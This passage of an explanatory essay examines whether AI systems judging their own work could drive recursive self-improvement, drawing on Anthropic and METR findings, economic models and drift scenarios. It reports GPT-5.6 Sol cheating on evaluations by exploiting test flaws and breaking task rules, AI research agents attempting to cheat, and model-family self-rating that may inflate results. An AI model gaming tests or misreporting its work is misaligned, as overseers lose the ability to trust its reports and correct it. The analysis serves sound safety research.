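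Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a weaker model can improve a stronger one when it can use benchmarks to check which changes work. The method made Opus 4.8 behave more safely, but nobody tested whether it also made the model better at doing this research, which recursive self-improvement would require.

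Unlike the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, Claude didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking or whether a result was important, because the benchmarks determined both. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique, so much of the work was refining a known idea. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so people would still have to notice a new failure and work out how to measure it. It also acknowledges that it didn't test whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

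### Systems that pursue the score

A measurable goal creates a different problem, because an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests or broke task rules, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

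| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also says that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even though they differ only in what counts as success.

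This difficulty would be worse in a self-evaluation loop. METR could inspect the attempts and decide which to count, but without an outside check, the model that benefits from a shortcut would also decide whether the shortcut was acceptable. Simonds and colleagues saw small models learn to win approval with misleading calculations, and METR's results suggest that greater capability doesn't by itself eliminate this kind of behaviour.

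Anthropic found much less cheating in its alignment experiment. Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and flagged cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's own attempts to misbehave usually show up in its written reasoning. But the figure depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others, and Anthropic warns that the method might not work on future models.

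### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also uses its own models to measure how far they have taken over its research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems are speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. Kirgis and colleagues note that some of the evidence it offered was Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model.

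In September Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings.

A model that rates records of work by its own model family could easily be too generous. Suppose Claude led 100 of 1,000 pieces of work. If the rater identified 90 of those but also wrongly counted 170 of the other 900, it would put Claude's share at 26% instead of 10%.

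The low figure for February makes this error less likely. A rater that wrongly counted almost a fifth of the work could hardly have reported less than 1% six months earlier. So the increase is probably partly real, if Anthropic used the same rater and definitions throughout. But the rater may also have started giving higher ratings because the records changed. For instance, a newer Claude may write more confident plans and summaries, which could make it look more in charge than it was. People could test for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

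The index measures how much work Anthropic hands over, so even a perfectly accurate one would reveal little about how well Claude recognises valuable research. An agent could lead a project by choosing and running experiments until a test score rises, as Claude did in the alignment study. It could also lead one badly, as the agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and the supervisor might then throw the results away. The index is useful for the separate question of whether AI research is speeding up.

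### Training rewards that companies keep private

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that laboratories don't publish all the rewards they use to train frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how much self-evaluation the training already includes. Sutskever thought some companies might already be using value functions, and nothing they have published rules that out.

OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote long proofs in ordinary language without using a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said shortly before, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning but did not disclose many details of how it built and trained the model. A language model may have graded proofs during training. DeepSeek later showed with DeepSeekMath-V2 that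 this can work, and published its reward formulas. OpenAI's model could also have learned from tasks with checkable answers and applied that skill to proofs.

Companies do release some information. Wen and colleagues' comparison with the assistant trained using Internal Coherence Maximization revealed that Anthropic used a reward model built on human labels in production. METR reports that OpenAI avoids penalising its models for what they write in their reasoning, so that training gives them less incentive to hide their intentions. This does not tell us what scores the finished answers.

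In July OpenAI said at a product launch that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's capabilities and risks.

Outside evaluators can learn more in private. After examining an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported no changes in "training incentives" that would significantly affect the risks it was assessing, but its post did not describe those incentives. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post.

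This makes even the most impressive results hard to interpret. The 722 manuscripts would look the same whether OpenAI trained its mathematical model mainly on the verdicts of another copy of the model or mainly on rewards from Lean. If the verdicts came mainly from the other copy, the manuscripts could be the best evidence so far that self-judgement works on difficult problems. If Lean supplied most of the reward, they would be another success for outside checks, as AlphaZero was.

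## Whether such a loop would make capabilities grow sharply faster

Even if a self-evaluation loop worked, how fast capabilities grew would depend on how large each gain was compared with the last, how long each round took, and what else AI research needs besides good judgement. A model could keep improving itself for years without improving any faster.

### The case for a sharp acceleration

Developers can train reasoning most reliably where they have labels or an automatic check. A model that judged its own reasoning well would need neither, so the supply of problems with known answers or automatic checks would no longer limit its training. It could practise on any subject in which it could set itself a question, including law, military strategy and the planning of research. Each improvement in its judging would improve the feedback used to train its reasoning, and better reasoning should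 also improve its judging, since finding the flaw in an argument takes reasoning. Companies already own enormous numbers of chips, and could use them for the new method as soon as someone discovered it.

The argument that the acceleration would be sudden depends on the claim about chips, which people on an AI safety forum have debated at length. One participant described the missing ability as autonomous learning, in which a model's weights keep improving for as long as it runs. AlphaZero, one of the first programs to learn this way, became superhuman within days. The participant argued that if autonomous learning worked stably in language models, the advance could be just as abrupt and would not be limited to one subject.

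Another participant replied that the same is true of any big improvement that arrives late. Suppose developers spend years scaling up a wasteful method because nobody can think of a better one. When somebody does, the hardware is already there, and the effective computing power behind the best models might jump a hundredfold in a short time. But this requires someone to find a method that works very well before anyone finds one that works fairly well, and research rarely goes in that order. The reply seems right to me, because majority voting and self-rewarding already work fairly well, and laboratories can adopt each improvement to them as it comes.

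Byrnes expects someone to build AI that works more like the brain, and he expects the big change to come from that rather than from language models. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he said that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, while the brain gets its ability from reinforcement learning and planning. He thinks language models have weaknesses that will never go away, especially on subjects no human has written about. If he is right, disappointing results from self-training language models are weak evidence of how fast a brain-like system would learn. They don't support a fast takeoff either, and his view is hard to test until somebody builds such a system.

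### Adding up the rounds

Suppose the first round of a loop gains 8 points on some open-ended scale of ability, and each later round gains a fraction ρ of the one before. The total is

8 + 8ρ + 8ρ² + … = 8/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the rounds gain 8, 4, 2, 1 points and so on, and the total approaches 16. If ρ is 0.9, it approaches 80. If ρ is exactly 1, every round gains 8 points, so the total grows without limit but at a constant rate per round. Each round gains more than the last only when ρ is above 1.

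The length of the rounds matters too. If ρ is 0.5 and the rounds take eight months, then four, then two, and so on, the model gains one point a month until it stops at 16 points after 16 months. If ρ is 1 and the rounds shrink in the same way, the total gain becomes infinite within the same 16 months. In practice, the rounds can't keep shrinking, because training and testing a model takes time.

Few experiments with self-judging models ran for enough rounds to estimate ρ. The table gives rough values for those that did. For the two rows that combine several rounds, I assumed that ρ stayed constant.

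| Experiment | Reported gains | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: the judge's agreement with human rankings | 1.7 points, then 1.3 | 0.76 |
| Wu and colleagues: win rate with ordinary self-rewarding | 12.0 points over three rounds, then 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Wu and colleagues: win rate with meta-rewarding | 12.6 points over three rounds, then 3.9 | about 0.96 |
| Mendes and Ritter: success at online shopping | 10.2 points, then a loss of 10.6 | below 0 |

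All four are below 1. So are the gains in Song and colleagues' experiment, where the generation-verification gap almost vanished within three rounds. Sun and colleagues' equations also give a value below 1 as long as answering improves faster than judging.

None of these numbers is precise enough to extrapolate from. If meta-rewarding had a ρ of 0.96, its win rate would eventually gain another 94 points and reach about 133%, which is impossible. A ρ above 1 would be no more reliable after so few rounds. In the three-vote example, ρ starts at about 1.4 and stays above 1 through the fourth round, but accuracy can never exceed 60%. Showing that a loop sustains itself would require running it for many rounds on a scale without a nearby ceiling, and nobody has published such a run with no outside check.

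### The returns to AI research

A self-evaluation loop would be one part of a larger loop, in which AI systems help with every kind of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from the economics of innovation to study when the larger loop would produce self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. In the model, machines that can design better machines don't guarantee this acceleration, because research may get harder faster than the researchers get better. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

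The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which can then do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

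ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here Ȧ is the rate at which A improves and C is the capability of the models. The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. The product describes the route through more capable models. After some rearranging, and with human and AI work combined into a single quantity called research effort, the condition becomes

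(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

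The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold increase.

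### How much the threshold can move

The comparison of 9% with 15% is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate behind the 9% is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger to sustain itself.

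Using other published numbers can reverse this conclusion. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year when post-training and everything else is included. If that replaces the threefold figure and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. This combination of inputs is probably wrong, since research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

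In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the middle factor to rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

A reliable self-judge would mainly affect that middle factor. If people are currently needed because agents lack research taste, then agents that could tell early which projects were failing would add much more to research effort. So a self-evaluation loop could matter a great deal even if its own ρ stayed below 1. It might improve a model's judgement for three rounds and then stall, but that improvement could still take AI research as a whole over the threshold.

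### Why an acceleration might be narrow or short

In the model, progress can also accelerate in some abilities and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Acceleration requires only the narrow ones to feed back into AI development. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and making training cheaper, but slowly at medicine or management, where results are harder to check. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all abilities.

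An acceleration could also end quickly if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes costing $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a thousand times cheaper still leaves a total of just over $50 million. From then on, progress depends on the process that AI hasn't improved.

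Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time that an improvement takes to come back as better research. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains build on one another when R is above 1 and fade when R is below 1. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half the benefit survives, R is 0.75. If better evaluation of AI-written proposals raised the surviving share to 80%, R would be 1.2.

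More chips or researchers speed up progress in this model without necessarily changing R. This is why Burtsev warns that fast progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop may look unremarkable at first. The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. With R at 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can't double more often than every six months, however much a laboratory spends. If a field has a finite stock of good ideas, σ eventually rises enough to bring R below 1 again, until somebody finds a new approach.

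Laboratories also learn from one another, which can put the industry as a whole above the threshold even if no single laboratory would be above it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's, so that together they have an R of 1.1.

Burtsev's simulations depend on parameters that nobody has measured, so the dates in them aren't forecasts. They illustrate how much capabilities can grow while R stays below the threshold of 1. Without any feedback, his example reaches a level he labels superintelligence after 96 years. With weak feedback, and R below 1 the whole time, it takes 74 years, and with very strong feedback it takes five.

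### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve models, but he expects so much friction that progress will be closer to linear than explosive. He argues that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

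He also expects extra agents to help less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents and perhaps something out of thirty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how this limits the total:

speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/n]

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided among n workers. If p is 90%, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 10,000 workers finish slightly less than 10 times as fast, because the other 10% takes the same time however many workers there are.

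A reader of Interconnects asked whether that friction is fixed or just today's bottleneck. If AI took over most of the remaining work and p rose to 99%, the limit would rise from 10 to 100. Much of the work Lambert thinks can't be divided is human judgement about which tasks are worth doing, so a model with a good value function would undermine the strongest part of his argument. Another reader replied that models can create an almost unlimited supply of useful mathematical data. That is a weaker answer, because programs can already check results in mathematics.

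Finally, Lambert notes that an experiment on a frontier model can use an enormous amount of computing power, and he doubts that any company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars without people deciding what to fund. A company could hand over that decision if the systems had a good enough record, but with so much money at risk, it would have good reason to do so slowly.

### Experiments still take time

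An AI system that thinks faster than a human researcher still has to wait for training runs to finish. A forum participant gave an example in which a human researcher spends a week choosing an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI system spends an hour choosing one that has a 75% chance. If the experiment itself takes three weeks, the human averages half a success every 28 days and the AI system averages three-quarters of a success about every 21 days. The AI system is only twice as productive, even though it chooses better experiments and does so much faster. It might do better by finding shorter experiments that answer the same question, which a value function would also help with.

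Many improvements to algorithms also seem to help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of its algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips, so AI systems could discover many methods that nobody could yet use.

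How much agents contribute depends a lot on what people have already tried. Anthropic co-founder Clark reports in *Automating AI Research*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, that successive Claude models got much better at speeding up the training code for a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. That is a large gain, but the code the models started with still had plenty of room for improvement.

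METR ran a harder test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took about 16 hours of skilled work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models this highly optimised code and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples, and notes the common complaint that they take only the low-hanging fruit. Stronger agents can find harder improvements, so this limit isn't permanent, but early gains on easy problems are a poor guide to how long the gains will last.

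### Subjects that need the outside world

The case for sharp acceleration depends on self-judging training extending to every subject. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that synthetic (model-generated) data has worked well for mathematics and code, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Optimists expect AI to automate its own software research first, then discover how to learn other subjects from very little real-world data. The second step is doubtful, and success at the first would not guarantee it.

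*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research because they expect general superintelligence to follow soon after. The sceptical answer is that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of them, and for most of the economy the only source is slow and expensive contact with the real world. A model could generate and judge a million negotiations, but it would be learning from its own assumptions about how people behave.

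This is a strong objection to rapid progress in everything at once, but a weaker one to rapid progress in AI research, where most experiments run on a computer. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have recently become so good at, with many easy discoveries available to anyone persistent enough. The comparison fits small experiments with a clear score better than it fits a new training method whose value appears only after months of computing on thousands of chips.

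### Is progress already speeding up?

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam thought that such a loop would not make capabilities grow sharply faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates imply that it would have to be a little less than twice as strong, though their lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity give a result much closer to Naam's. Noahpinion lists his other reasons, which were that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain was getting more expensive, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. In the same month Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress.

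By late November the evidence had changed. After studying Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that in October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes this finding along with Anthropic's statement, in the documents for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

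The wording of that definition matters because progress can double for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because it used Anthropic's private version of the capabilities index, and Anthropic removed a good deal of data from the public report. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who complained about these redactions or argued that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

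Naam's statement that there was no sign of acceleration is therefore out of date, at least for one company and for tasks with a clear definition of success. His argument about diminishing returns may still be right. A laboratory that goes from one unit of progress a year to two, and then stays there, has had a large one-off gain. With self-sustaining acceleration, it would go on to three and then four without more chips or staff, and Anthropic has been adding both. The finding also provides little evidence about self-judgement, because well-specified tasks are the easiest to check from outside.

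### What forecasters expect

Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI research will be possible with no human involvement, using a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He doesn't think this needs radical new ideas, because he says most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models are already good at much of that work. On a test of whether agents can train small models for particular tasks, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions made by expert human teams.

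Clark also gives some evidence against his view. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played a famous move that no expert had expected, and he thinks it is a mildly bad sign that ten years later AI has produced nothing comparable to replace it as the standard example. But models are getting better at the judgement that research needs. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

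Even if Clark is right about who will do the research, that research might not accelerate, and the threshold concerns how much faster the next improvement arrives. Forecasters who have considered speed directly are more cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters with good records gave 8%. Those forecasts came before most of the recent progress.

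Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. The sample is small, and the 23 experts agreed only that an explosion is possible. The risk rating also reflects concerns beyond how fast capabilities would grow.

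### Standards that drift

A self-evaluation loop could be dangerous even if it were slow, because the scores used in training also shape the model's goals. Human labels bring people's standards into every round of training, however imperfectly. If the model supplies the scores instead, each version learns from the previous version's standards, and small departures from what people wanted can build up.

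Suppose a model judges medical advice and gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound certain. Training on those scores makes its advice more confident. The next judge is trained on that advice, so it scores ordinary caution a little lower. After twenty rounds, the model might mark an answer down for saying "see a doctor if this continues". Its scores would have risen throughout, and nothing inside the loop would have shown a problem.

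Clark calculates how such errors compound. If a method for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it is about 95% accurate (0.999⁵⁰) after 50 generations and about 61% accurate after 500. This assumes that the errors never cancel out and that nobody corrects them. If an outside check caught nine out of ten errors, accuracy after 500 generations would still be about 95%. So even an imperfect check would prevent most of the loss, as long as it did not miss the same errors as the model.

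The change of method Byrnes expects would make drift harder to control. He thinks today's models are fairly well behaved partly because they imitate people, and he fears that systems built mainly on reinforcement learning would have a very different disposition. A model that learned its values from its own judgements, with fewer human examples to imitate, would be a step toward such systems.

Faster progress makes these problems worse because it leaves less time to notice them. If it takes three months to test a model thoroughly, testers can keep up with one new model a year, but with one a month, each model will have had about three successors by the time its tests are finished. The laboratory would then have to wait, test less, or let AI systems do the testing, and using AI systems brings back the problem of a judge that nobody has checked. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement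 might increase the risk of people losing control, and that methods for securing, monitoring and shaping AI would become much more important.

### Proposals for keeping people involved

The AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose "co-improvement", in which developers would build systems that are good at doing AI research with people, rather than trying to remove people from it. In Clark's summary, people and AI would work together on tests, experiments, ways of evaluating the results, safety, and how to release the technology. The aim is for both to become more capable and eventually reach "co-superintelligence".

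Co-improvement would keep human standards in the process where they matter most, such as in deciding what counts as a good result. It could also improve the research if people notice mistakes that models share. But if people slow the work down, a company that leaves them out will move faster, and co-improvement offers no obvious way to stop it. People might also stay in the process in name only, approving experiments they no longer understand. Clark is also doubtful, and compares the proposal to a scene in the television series *The Wire* in which a rising crime boss says "You want it to be one way" to a security guard who is trying to enforce the law.

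Hyperdimensional instead supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but not laws against using AI to improve AI, which researchers have done for a long time. That distinction is sensible, since banning the use of AI to improve AI would cover a great deal of ordinary programming, but it is hard to write into law. A director who approves a month of AI-led experiments after reading a two-page summary is formally in control, but a regulator would need to know whether that director could have spotted a bad plan.

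Better measurement would help with any of these approaches. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish most of this without revealing how a model works. But publication is voluntary, and Anthropic's redactions show how much a company may withhold even after letting in outside investigators. The list also omits how much of the reward in training comes from a model's own judgement, which bears most directly on drift.
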